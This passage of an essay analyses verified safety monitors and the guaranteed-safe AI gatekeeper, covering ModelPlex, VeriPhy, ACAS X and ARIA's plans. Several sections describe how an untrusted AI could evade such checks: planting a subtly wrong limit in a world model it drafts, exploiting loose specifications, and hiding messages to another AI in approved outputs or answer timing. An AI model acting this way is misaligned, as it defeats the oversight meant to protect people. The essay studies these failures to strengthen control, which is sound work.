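We can show by induction that the inequalities limit the risk. Let pₙ(s) be the probability that the machine fails within n steps of state s. Then p₀(s) is 1 for failure and 0 for every other state, so it is at most V(s). Now suppose that pₙ is at most V in every state. The probability of failing within n + 1 steps of s is the weighted average of pₙ over the possible next states. That is at most the same average of V, which the checker has found to be at most V(s). The bound therefore holds for any number of steps,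 so the probability of ever failing from start is at most 0.002.

With four states, the numbers are as easy to find as to check. In large systems, especially those that can return to earlier states, finding them is harder than checking them. The AI has to find values that work together across the whole system, while the checker can take one state at a time and look only at the states it leads to. The AI can use any method, including guessing with a neural network, because a bad guess violates at least one of the inequalities.

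Suppose the degraded machine really fails with probability 0.2, not 0.02. The risk from start is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, ten times the certified limit. The checker still accepts the certificate, because it takes the probabilities from the model and the arithmetic is correct. If the model had contained the true figure, the first average would have been 0.2, and the checker would have rejected the claim of 0.02. A more careful checker or a second independent one would also accept the certificate, since it would use the same wrong number.

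The policy can also be wrong. If its author forgets to list a harmful state as a failure, the AI can give that state a value of 0, and the certificate will pass.

Proof-carrying code meets part of Anderson's third requirement very well. The proof search can be any size and need not be trusted, and the checker can be small enough for people to read or even verify. But the policy and the model remain in the trusted base, and their size depends on the task. For the Sparc, they already took up nearly twice as many lines as the checker.

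The model also needs a different kind of evidence from the certificate. The checker can confirm the limit of 0.002 with only a few multiplications. To be 95 percent confident that the degraded machine fails at most 2 percent of the time, engineers would have to observe about 150 degraded runs without a failure, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ is just under 0.05. Only one run in ten becomes degraded, so that would take about 1,500 runs, unless the engineers can put the machine into the degraded state on purpose. They or someone they trust would also have to run the trials, because an untrusted producer could misreport the results.

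## Verified monitors for cars and aircraft, where the world model is a short formula

A proof checker accepts or rejects a certificate without comparing the model with the world. Engineers can add that comparison for vehicles and other machines that follow simple physics. The world model for these machines is a few equations of motion, and sensors can show many times a second whether the machine is moving as the equations predict. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to derive such run-time checks from a safety proof, so that the checks are provably correct.

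### From a proof about a model to a check on the machine

Mitsch and Platzer used a water tank as their main example. A controller measures the water level x and chooses a flow f, which is positive to fill the tank and negative to drain it. The level must never exceed a maximum m. In the model, the level changes at exactly the chosen rate, and the controller runs again after at most ε seconds. It may choose any flow that satisfies

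−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

where −1 is the fastest the tank can drain, in litres per second. Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres, it contains 9.8, and the controller runs at least every half second. The largest permitted inflow is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 litres per second, which would fill the tank exactly by the next check. A theorem prover can show that every run of this model, however long, keeps the level between 0 and m.

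But the theorem is only about the model, and the real controller may contain a bug or the real tank may have a leak. Mitsch and Platzer check whether the model allows each change in the measurements, because a test of x ≤ m would fail only once the tank had overflowed. If at least one run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one, the current state is safe, because the proof covers all the model's runs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a set of rules for self-driving cars.

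A computer can't easily search for such a run while the machine is operating, because the model contains loops, free choices and differential equations. The theorem prover therefore derives in advance a formula in ordinary arithmetic that, when true, guarantees such a run exists, so the monitor only has to insert the measured numbers. Writing this formula by hand is error-prone. For example, the model sets a clock to zero at the start of each cycle, and an engineer might wrongly require it to read zero at the end too.

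ModelPlex produces three monitors. One of them, the controller monitor, tests each of the controller's choices before it takes effect. If the tank's controller selects a flow of 0.6 litres per second when the limit is 0.4, the monitor replaces that choice with a fallback that the proof covers, such as closing the valves.

The model monitor checks afterwards whether the system moved as the model predicted. At 0.4 litres per second, the level should rise from 9.8 to 10 litres in half a second. If the sensor reads 9.9, there may be a leak, a stuck valve or a bad sensor. The proof no longer applies, so the machine switches to its fallback. The monitor has to tolerate small deviations, because no real tank follows the equation exactly. If it raises frequent alarms, the engineers should revise the model.

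By the time the model monitor detects a problem, the tank may already have overflowed. The prediction monitor guards against this by allowing in advance for a limited error in the inflow. Suppose the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.1 litres per second. Choosing 0.4 litres per second could then add 0.25 litres before the next check, so the prediction monitor rejects it and accepts at most 0.3. Engineers have to supply the limit on the error, because without one the water might rise by any amount between two readings and no monitor could guarantee anything.

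### A car on a wet road

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its controller wants to accelerate at rate A. The monitor will run again after t seconds, and the brakes can slow the car at rate B. Accelerating is safe if the car could still stop in time by braking at the next check, which requires a gap of at least

vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from its new, higher speed. With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², t = 0.1 s and B = 6 m/s², the required gap is 2 + 0.01 + 34.0 = 36.0 metres.

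On a wet road the brakes may slow the car at only 4 m/s², which raises the required gap to 53.0 metres. If the monitor still uses 6 m/s², it will approve acceleration at a gap of 40 metres. The table shows a car whose controller accelerates whenever the monitor permits it.

| Time | Speed | Actual gap | Gap required with B = 6 | Monitor's decision | Distance needed to stop on the wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
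| 0.0 s | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 36.0 m | Accelerate | 50.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 20.2 m/s | 38.0 m | 36.7 m | Accelerate | 51.0 m |
| 0.2 s | 20.4 m/s | 36.0 m | 37.4 m | Brake | 52.0 m |

The car would stop more than a metre short of the obstacle on a dry road, but on the wet road it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (41 km/h).

The model monitor raises no alarm during the first 0.2 seconds, because the wrong number affects only braking and the car is still accelerating at 2 m/s², as the model predicts. After the first tenth of a second of braking, the speed should be 19.8 m/s, but the sensors show 20.0. If the monitor allows less than 0.2 m/s of slack, it detects the error at once. By then the car is already braking, which is the fallback, but it is 33.9 metres from the obstacle and needs 50 metres to stop.

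*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that monitors of this kind detect a departure from the model as soon as it has a measurable physical effect. For the brakes, that is too late. A car slowing at 3 m/s² behaves the same on both roads, so gentle braking earlier in the trip wouldn't have helped. Only hard braking reveals the limit, unless the car has another source of information, such as a sensor for water on the road.

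The prediction monitor doesn't solve the problem either if it allows only for errors in the motion until the next check. If the car might accelerate by 1 m/s² more than the controller requested, the required gap rises only to 36.4 metres, because the stopping distance still assumes braking at 6 m/s². The designer has to put the lower braking figure into the safety condition itself, and the car will then keep 17 metres more distance than it needs on a dry road. The proof holds for any positive B, so the designer can't use it to choose the value.

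### Carrying the guarantee down to machine code

The formulas above use exact real numbers, but a processor rounds. Near the limit, a rounding error could turn a refusal into an approval. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that rules this out. The tools take a model that engineers have proved safe and generate a program that runs in a loop. The program gets a decision from the untrusted controller, checks it, and sends either that decision or the fallback to the motors. It then reads the sensors and checks the new readings against the model.

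The program represents each number by a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the gap is between 35 and 37 metres and the car needs 36, the result is unknown, and the program uses the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whatever is true of the bounds is also true of the real numbers between them. The verified CakeML compiler then translates the program into machine code.

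Bohrer and colleagues listed the parts of this chain that must still be trusted, including the logical cores of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines), a small hand-written parser, and the software that settles arithmetic questions. They also assumed that the untrusted controller can't write to the monitor's memory, which a kernel such as seL4 could ensure.

The proofs also assume that the code for reading the sensors returns the true state of the world. The researchers tested their system on a small wheeled robot whose laser distance sensor could be wrong by 3 centimetres, so they added a safety margin of about that size. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second. One controller deliberately sped the robot up as it neared the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about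 2.6 centimetres away.

The researchers also simulated obstacles that moved to cause a collision and disturbances larger than the model allows, and the monitor detected both. But once the world departs from the model, the program can't guarantee anything, so it reports a violation and hands control to ordinary, unverified code. The proof is the evidence for safety within the model. The experiments mainly show that the checks are fast enough and don't stop the robot needlessly.

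### Comparing an aircraft table with a proof

A person can write the braking rule by hand, but the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) relies on a huge table that a computer optimised. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed the system on large passenger aircraft. In flight, ACAS X uses the table to choose an advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The optimisation heavily penalised near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also lightly penalised each alert, since alerts disrupt the pilot's work.

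Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied the table as part of the system's development. The table was too large to verify directly, so they first worked out the positions and speeds at which following each advisory is safe. Their model has two aircraft, one with ACAS X and one intruder. Both fly in straight lines as seen from above, and the intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate. The pilot responds to an advisory within a set delay, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.

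When an advisory tells a pilot to climb, the lowest path that complies is a curve followed by a straight line. The advisory is safe if the intruder always stays below or to the side of the danger zone around this path. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no near collision can occur in the model if every advisory meets this condition. They also converted the condition into arithmetic, so a computer can test an advisory without simulating the flight. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a way to derive the arithmetic automatically.

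The researchers then tested the advice for all 648,591,384,375 combinations of position, speed and previous advisory in the table. They counted a disagreement wherever the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another available advisory would have met it. They found 15.2 billion disagreements (2.3 percent) if the pilot reacts after three seconds and 15.6 billion (2.4 percent) if the pilot reacts immediately. The remaining combinations were not all safe, because in some of them no advisory meets the condition.

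In one disagreement, the intruder starts 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. The intruder is descending at 50 feet per second, and the other aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass each other after about 22 seconds with roughly 1,000 feet of vertical separation. But the table's advice to the climbing pilot is not to climb. If the pilot follows it, the aircraft gains another 155 feet as it levels off, while the intruder descends about 1,110 feet. The advice therefore causes a near collision, with only about 66 feet of vertical separation.

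Jeannin and colleagues traced this behaviour largely to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate. A later paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), described a similar case that the ACAS X team had also found in its own simulations and was correcting. The researchers turned many other disagreements into test encounters for the full system.

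ACAS X avoided a near collision in many of these tests by changing its advice later. The 2015 model assumed that the pilot would follow an advisory forever unless the system issued another that was safe on its own. The 2016 study therefore added a looser condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. The researchers tried 16 settings for pilot delay and acceleration. The strict condition, applied to about 196 billion of the combinations in the table, gave about 15 billion disagreements at each setting. The looser one gave between 32 million and 899 million.

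These remaining cases deserve more attention because a later correction might not prevent a near collision. Not all of them are dangerous, though, since the condition assumes the worst about the pilot and rejects some safe advice. The comparison also assumed that the positions of both aircraft were known exactly, and it tested only the points in the table. The system calculates scores for situations between those points too, and an advisory can have the best score there without having it at any of the surrounding points.

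Other researchers have since relaxed some of the model's assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the intruder's pilot makes independent decisions and may make a collision more likely, perhaps out of confusion.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers how to build the safety condition into ACAS X. The developers could penalise unsafe advice in the optimisation, use the condition to adjust the scores in flight, or add a check in the style of ModelPlex that would test the final advisory and replace it if necessary. The check would be an extra component, but it would test each advisory in the situation at hand, so nobody would have to verify the whole table or the regions between its points.

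### The same formulas around neural networks

A neural network that drives a car is like the ACAS X table in that nobody can easily tell from its contents what it will do. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes three ways to use one ModelPlex formula with such a network. One is to check each action as the car drives and replace a bad one with a fallback, as in VeriPhy. Another is to restrict the network's options to actions the formula allows and take the one the network rates highest. This method, called shielding, keeps more of the network's skill than switching to a single fallback.

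The remaining method checks the network before anyone uses it. A program searches for a state in which the proof's conditions hold but the network would choose an action that the formula forbids. In the paper's example, the car's position p must stay above zero. The network picks a velocity v, which the car keeps for T seconds, so the formula requires p + Tv > 0. If T is 0.1 seconds and the car is at 2 metres, a velocity of −15 m/s is acceptable because it leaves the car at 0.5 metres, but −25 m/s is not. If the search covers every permitted state and finds no violation, the network's choices need no checking at run time. The search program then becomes part of the trusted base, and somebody still has to check that the world fits the model.

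Shields can also use proofs that leave some quantities unspecified, as in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). For the car on the wet road, a designer could prove the braking rule once for every value of B. The car could start with the cautious value of 4 and use a higher one only when it has good evidence that the road is dry. That evidence would come from measurements, so it could be wrong.

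Designers also have to decide how far a measurement may differ from the prediction before the monitor intervenes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes setting these thresholds from tests of the implemented system, with the proofs supplying the form of each check. This seems sensible, but it makes the monitor's reliability depend partly on whether the tests included conditions like those the vehicle will meet.

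### What the monitors still have to trust

The code that makes the decision is tiny. For the car it is one comparison, and Bohrer and colleagues have shown that people can prove such code correct down to the machine instructions. If Anderson's third requirement covers only the mechanism, these monitors clearly meet it. If it covers the whole trusted base, the difficulty is with the sensors and the physical constants, which designers trust without proof. The equations of motion are no obstacle, because they fit on a page and an engineer can compare each line with the vehicle.

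Suppose the car's distance sensor always reads 5 metres too far. At a true gap of 35 metres it reports 40, and the monitor approves acceleration that needs a gap of 36.0 metres even on a dry road. The model monitor can't detect this because it compares the changes between readings with the car's speed, and the changes are correct. It would detect a sudden jump of 5 metres, but an attacker who can feed the sensor false signals could add the error gradually, staying within the slack that the monitor allows at each step. The attacker wouldn't have to alter any code, so protecting the monitor's memory isn't enough to make the system tamperproof.

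The constants include the strength of the brakes and the reaction time of the pilot. Like the failure rate of the four-state machine, they must be measured, and they may change with the weather or the pilot. A model monitor improves on a certificate because it keeps testing the model while the vehicle runs, but it tests only the parts of the model in use at the time.

The check is always invoked only if no command can bypass it. VeriPhy's program sends commands to the motors itself, so it checks every command as long as the motors accept none from anywhere else. With ACAS X, a pilot can ignore a safe advisory, and checking the advisory can't prevent that.

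These monitors also can't always keep a vehicle safe by refusing an action, a problem that Anderson's panel didn't face because a security kernel can always protect data by refusing an access. If a monitor refuses to let a car accelerate, the car still keeps moving. At 20 m/s on the wet road, every available action leads to a collision once the gap is less than 50 metres. In more than ten billion situations in the ACAS X comparison, no advisory met the safety condition. The monitor therefore has to intervene while a safe action still exists, and it can do that only if the model correctly predicts what will happen next.

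## The guaranteed-safe AI gatekeeper and everything it has to trust

The braking rule for a car fits on one line, and sensors can test much of the model behind it many times a second. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want similar guarantees for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that nobody can describe so briefly. Their gatekeeper could use a proof checker as small as the one for the Sparc, but much more of the gatekeeper's safety would depend on assumptions that the checker does not verify.

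### How the 2024 framework grades its parts

Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of designs. They listed the kinds of world model, safety specification and verifier a developer might use, in order of how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain the assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
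| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formulas for a few simple properties | Random tests built from a template |
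| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formulas that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas that AI assembles from parts people have audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
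| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The columns are independent, so level 4 in one does not correspond to level 4 in another. Dalrymple and colleagues judged that only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 were strong enough for the guarantees they wanted. They put the best automated evaluations of 2024 at level 3.

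The top level for world models covers rules that hold whatever the world is like. "The AI never sends a setting above 180 megawatts" is such a rule, because it concerns only the AI's output. Whether 180 megawatts is safe depends on the power lines, so a developer who wants to keep them from overheating needs a world model from a lower level.

A developer can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a machine and a weaker one of the people around it. The guarantee is then only as good as the weakest model it depends on. A level 9 verifier could prove a plan safe according to a level 1 simulator without detecting any of the simulator's mistakes.

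Dalrymple and colleagues argued that people don't need to understand the AI or its formal proofs, only the human-written code that checks the proofs, which can be a few hundred lines long. That length is realistic for a very simple proof language. The Sparc checker had 803 lines of C, whereas Lean's kernel has around 20,000. But to know what a proof establishes, people also have to understand the specification and the world model, which may be far longer than the checker.

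### ARIA's original gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the first plan for ARIA's programme. The plan gave three jobs to frontier models, the most capable AI systems available. Some would build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and use it to define safety and success. Others would search for proofs that a system under an AI's control stays within a limit on risk, and would produce certificates. The third job was to turn a powerful model into a controller, a neural network that runs the system and is easier for people to verify.

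A proof checker, which would have its own proof of correctness, would test the certificates. Dalrymple did not expect a proof for the world model. Everyone would have to accept it as the truth about what can happen, so he called it a root of trust and wanted teams of people to audit it. AI "copilots" at or near human level would help experts write it in a language people could read.

He described the gatekeeper as "a targeted AI" that understands the consequences of another AI's actions. Such an AI is very different from the small mechanism of 1972, but the part that searches for proofs would not need to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects false certificates. Only the audit protects against errors by the part that writes the world model.

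Dalrymple also had the political aim of convincing governments and companies that they could confine superhuman AI to systems with quantitative guarantees and still earn more than 5 percent of what unconstrained AI would bring. He hoped that within 15 years such systems would protect humanity well enough to make the confinement unnecessary. In his simplified game-theoretic model, competitors who believed this could rationally agree to the confinement.

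### One proof for the controller, or one for each output

The 2024 framework allows developers to verify a controller once before deployment or to check each of its outputs. Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked means something different in each case.

In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier examines a policy, a function from everything the AI has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. A proof about a policy covers every action the controller might take, so developers can complete it before deployment. As with proof-carrying code, nobody then has to check individual actions. ARIA's plan for a specially trained controller fits this arrangement.

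"Always invoked" then means that no unapproved controller runs. Developers retrain neural networks often, and the old certificate no longer applies after even a slight change. The program that loads the controller could hash the network and start the controller only if the result matches the hash in the certificate. The running controller also has to be tamperproof, because an attacker who alters it in memory can change its actions without triggering another check.

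When the gatekeeper checks each output, "always invoked" keeps its 1972 meaning. Nobody has to verify the network, so the AI can be of any kind and its developers can retrain it at any time. But the AI needs a new certificate for every action, which may be practical for a grid that receives a setting every five minutes and would be much harder for a car that needs a decision every tenth of a second. The small risks of many approved outputs add up, so the gatekeeper also needs a limit on the total risk.

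Dalrymple and colleagues also suggested approving a controller for a limited period. If nobody verifies it again before the period ends, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. The gatekeeper therefore has to treat an expired approval as a refusal. Where shutting down would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a trustworthy backup controller has to take over, and that controller needs its own evidence of safety.

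### The trusted base, part by part

An error in any of the following parts could let a harmful action through.

| Part | What an error could do | Can it be small? | Can people prove it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accept a false certificate | Yes | Yes, given a model of the processor |
| Safety specification | Allow a harmful effect | For one machine, often; for harm in general, probably not | They can prove that it is consistent, but only an audit can show that it is what they want |
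| Translation from intent to formula | Produce a formula that means something else | For a simple rule, yes | No, only audit it |
| World model | Predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action | Depends on the domain | Only the parts that follow from accepted laws; people have to test and audit the rest |
| Sensors | Report a false state of the world | Often | The software, yes; people have to test the device |
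| Actuators | Carry out a different action, or obey someone else | Often | The software, yes; people have to test the device |
| Platform | Run the checker wrongly, or let the AI alter it | The kernel, yes; the processor, no | The kernel and its machine code, yes; people have to test the hardware |

The checker and the kernel come closest to Anderson's standard. The specification can be short and still be difficult to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues offered a definition of harm under which, roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than a default and another action would have left them better off.

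An AI might cut power to one street for an hour to prevent a wider blackout, when it could have chosen another street. The AI harmed the people on that street if the default is an uninterrupted supply, but not if the default is the blackout. Both definitions are precise enough for a checker to use, but people have to choose between them. If they choose a rule that only roughly matches what they want, a capable AI may find actions that satisfy the rule and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warned that a specification may have to be very accurate when the AI is good at planning.

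The translation from intent to formula may also involve AI. Dalrymple and colleagues described a way to train one system to translate written mathematics into formal statements while another tries to prove them. The first system treats a translation as correct if it can be proved and is as useful in other proofs as the original. This makes sense in mathematics, where a mistranslated theorem is often false and so can't be proved. It would be a poor test for safety specifications, because a rule that forbids less is easier to prove. If the correct limit for each power line is 100 megawatts, a formula that mistakenly allows 1,000 would be easier to guarantee. People would have to try the formula on examples to check that it matches their intentions.

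For sensors, actuators and processors, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a hierarchy of simple devices, each with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering. Engineers would combine these devices into larger systems and combine their proofs too. The proposal responds to attacks such as Rowhammer, which get past verified software by disturbing the hardware. But a proof about a design doesn't show that the factory built the device to that design, so somebody still has to inspect and test the devices.

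Physics also can't supply the whole world model. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that even perfect physical laws would not be enough to work out whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on what human cells are like, which scientists have to learn by observation. The same is true of the impedance of a power line or the habits of a city's residents.

### When an untrusted AI drafts the model

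Anderson worried about trap doors, hidden entry points that a developer leaves in a program to bypass its controls later. An AI that helps write the world model could do something similar without touching the gatekeeper's code.

For example, a cold power line can carry more current than a warm one, so a good model of the two-line grid would raise each line's limit of 100 megawatts in cold weather. Suppose an AI writes the model and sets the limit at 130 megawatts per line below −15°C, when the true figure is 110. The engineers have no measurements from nights that cold, so the model passes all their tests. One night the temperature falls to −18°C, and the AI proposes sending 250 megawatts. The model predicts 125 on each line, the checker accepts the certificate, and both lines overheat.

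The AI might have made an honest mistake, or it might have written the rule in order to exploit it. Either way, the auditors see the same plausible line of mathematics. They might catch the flaw in a one-page model, but they could easily miss it among thousands of similar rules.

Anderson's remedies for compilers, certification or an independent check of the output, do not work well for world models. People can compare a compiler's output with the source program, as seL4's developers did, but they can compare a world model only with the world, and the engineers had no data for the coldest nights.

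Developers can more easily limit what an AI can do if it searches for proofs than if it drafts world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a proof-searching AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it never learns much about the outside world. An AI that drafts world models has to know about the world, so developers can't restrict it in this way.

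Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework who now directs ARIA's programme, discussed this risk in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She opposed fully automating world modelling because it would expose people to an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception. She wanted narrow AI systems to assist human experts and the finished world models to remain fully open to audit.

Two teams could also draft models separately, with different AI systems, and look for situations where the models disagree. In the power-line example, a second model would probably contain a different limit for very cold nights. The designers could also treat any region without data as uncertain and keep the 100-megawatt limit there until someone measures a higher one. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly said that developers must record the conditions under which each part of a model applies. These measures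 reduce the AI's influence on the trusted base, but they require people to keep doing slow work while AI speeds up the work around it.

### How small errors in the model add up

If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues puts the probability that a provably safe policy is safe in reality at no less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it was right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Each further step multiplies this bound by another 1 − ε. As long as the model is right, the proof applies and the system is safe. A wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, so the probability of safety may be higher than this bound.

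| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | Guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 |

A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time thus gives a very weak guarantee over 1,000 steps, and 1,000 steps may be a short run. A grid that receives a setting every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps in a year. Even with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe year is only about 90 percent. To raise it to 99.9 percent, the engineers would need an ε of about one in 100 million.

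Engineers would also have to show that ε is that small. By the same reasoning as for the machine with four states, they need about three million steps without an error to be 95 percent confident that ε is at most one in a million. For one grid, that would take more than 28 years. Showing that ε meets the requirement of one in 100 million would take about 3,000 years, so testing one grid alone could not establish it. Engineers can shorten the testing by pooling data from similar grids or by deriving parts of the model from well-tested physics.

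The formula also assumes that the limit on ε holds at each step, whatever happened before. If the engineers know only each step's chance of error averaged over all possible histories, each error could occur in a different possible future. The guaranteed probability of avoiding every error is then only 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001.

More importantly, ε must hold for the actions the AI actually chooses. A model might be wrong about only one in a million randomly chosen settings. But an AI that searches for the most profitable setting with a valid certificate may find that one because the model underestimates its danger. Engineers therefore can't measure ε only from ordinary operation and then apply it to a powerful optimiser.

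Shorter approvals help less than the formula may suggest, because ten consecutive approvals for 100 steps each give the same guarantee as one approval for 1,000 steps. A new approval improves the overall guarantee only if the engineers have learned something in the meantime and corrected the model.

### Does an empirical model break the doctrine?

One can argue that the gatekeeper fails Anderson's requirement of proof or exhaustive testing, because its world model contains claims about things like cities and ecosystems, which can be neither proved nor exhaustively tested. The model may also have to grow whenever somebody gives the AI a wider task. On this view, the gatekeeper combines a small checker with a large trusted component that nobody can verify, much like GCOS III with an extra program in front of it.

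Defenders can answer that Anderson's mechanism also relied on unproved data, namely the clearances behind its table of permissions, and that a wrong impedance no more invalidates the doctrine than a wrong clearance does. seL4 also supports this argument, because its proofs depend on a processor model that people can test but not prove.

The comparison with clearances is fair but limited. A single wrong equation can affect every decision the gatekeeper makes, while a wrong clearance exposes only what one person is allowed to read. The AI may also help write the model, whereas the malicious user of 1972 had no part in deciding who received a clearance.

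If an administrator forgets an entry in a table of permissions, the mechanism refuses the access and someone complains, but if the author of a world model forgets a harmful effect, the model predicts no harm and the gatekeeper allows the action. Dalrymple and colleagues tried to address this by defining the world model as one that must cover all effects relevant to the specification and overestimate them where feasible. But people can only meet this requirement if they know which effects are relevant, and the audit will also miss any effect that nobody has thought of.

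Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, since such an AI would itself need to predict the world. However, it shows only that an accurate model can exist, perhaps inside a neural network that nobody understands, while the trusted base needs a model that people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a general AI, and doubted that it could also be interpretable.

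Their solution was to let the model specify a set of things that people might do, instead of predicting their behaviour exactly. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for every behaviour in the set. Before allowing a repair that takes one of the two power lines out of service, for example, a gatekeeper could assume that the city may use between 50 and 95 megawatts, without predicting when anyone will turn on a heater. An engineer can compare this range with years of records. If the range had to include every conceivable behaviour, it would exceed 100 megawatts, and the gatekeeper would never allow the repair.

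The argument that explicit assumptions are better than hidden ones is convincing as a comparison between methods. An engineer can dispute a written limit of 130 megawatts, but can't easily find the same assumption in the weights of a neural network. However, writing an assumption down doesn't verify it. The principle of keeping the trusted base small enough to verify still holds where the model is simple enough, or its ranges are wide enough, for people to test it thoroughly. In other domains, the gatekeeper may still be safer than the alternatives, but it would not meet the standard set by Anderson's panel.

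### Published objections and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the most detailed criticisms. As quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he argued that proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example was the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed, but no proof covered the physical landing or a defective transistor.

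Ammann agreed that the guarantees concern a model but replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 49, and that bound may be all the proof needs. She argued that, for the same reason, engineers don't need the complete data about the starting state that Dickson had considered necessary.

Her most ambitious example concerned viruses. Dickson doubted that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesiser, since predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating the whole body. Ammann suggested examining every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepted for the sake of caution.

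This is much easier than simulating a body, but she admitted that it is still beyond current capabilities. It also depends on biological assumptions that the proof can't check. The list of human proteins must be complete, the calculation of how they interact must be right, and viruses must have no other way in. Calling a model a cautious overestimate is also a claim about the world, so it needs evidence.

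The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because nobody can fully measure their own uncertainty. In reply, Ammann proposed proving something narrower. In a design known as black-box simplex, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier only has to show that, for the next two steps or so, the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller is always safe. If a prediction shows the system leaving the recoverable region, the simpler controller takes over at the next step.

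This shortens the period over which the model has to be right. But the designers also use a model to decide which states are recoverable, and that model can be wrong, as it was for the car on the wet road. Run-time checks against the sensors, which Ammann also recommended, detected that error too late.

An AI could also hide something in an output that passes every check, such as a message to another AI in the details of a design. Ammann proposed requiring a proof that the accepted solution is the only one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If 1,023 solutions would pass, the AI has 1,024 options, counting declining, and its choice can convey up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A designer can therefore allow more than one solution and still limit how much information the choice conveys. This calculation leaves out the time the AI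 takes to answer, which could also carry information unless the gatekeeper releases answers on a fixed schedule.

Dickson also asked how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann pointed to cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, and to tamper-resistant hardware. These can show that nobody has swapped the software, but they add the hardware and the keys to the trusted base, and they can't rule out a manufacturing defect.

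Ammann conceded that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, chaotic systems, and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits areas that science already describes well, such as grids and supply chains. She also limited it to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles, since a world model wouldn't include those principles. The 2024 framework had listed household robots and an AI that stabilises the climate as examples, and these limits would seem to exclude at least some versions of both. Within those limits, her replies to Dickson are fairly strong, but they answer Dietterich mainly by excluding the open world.

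### ARIA's change of course

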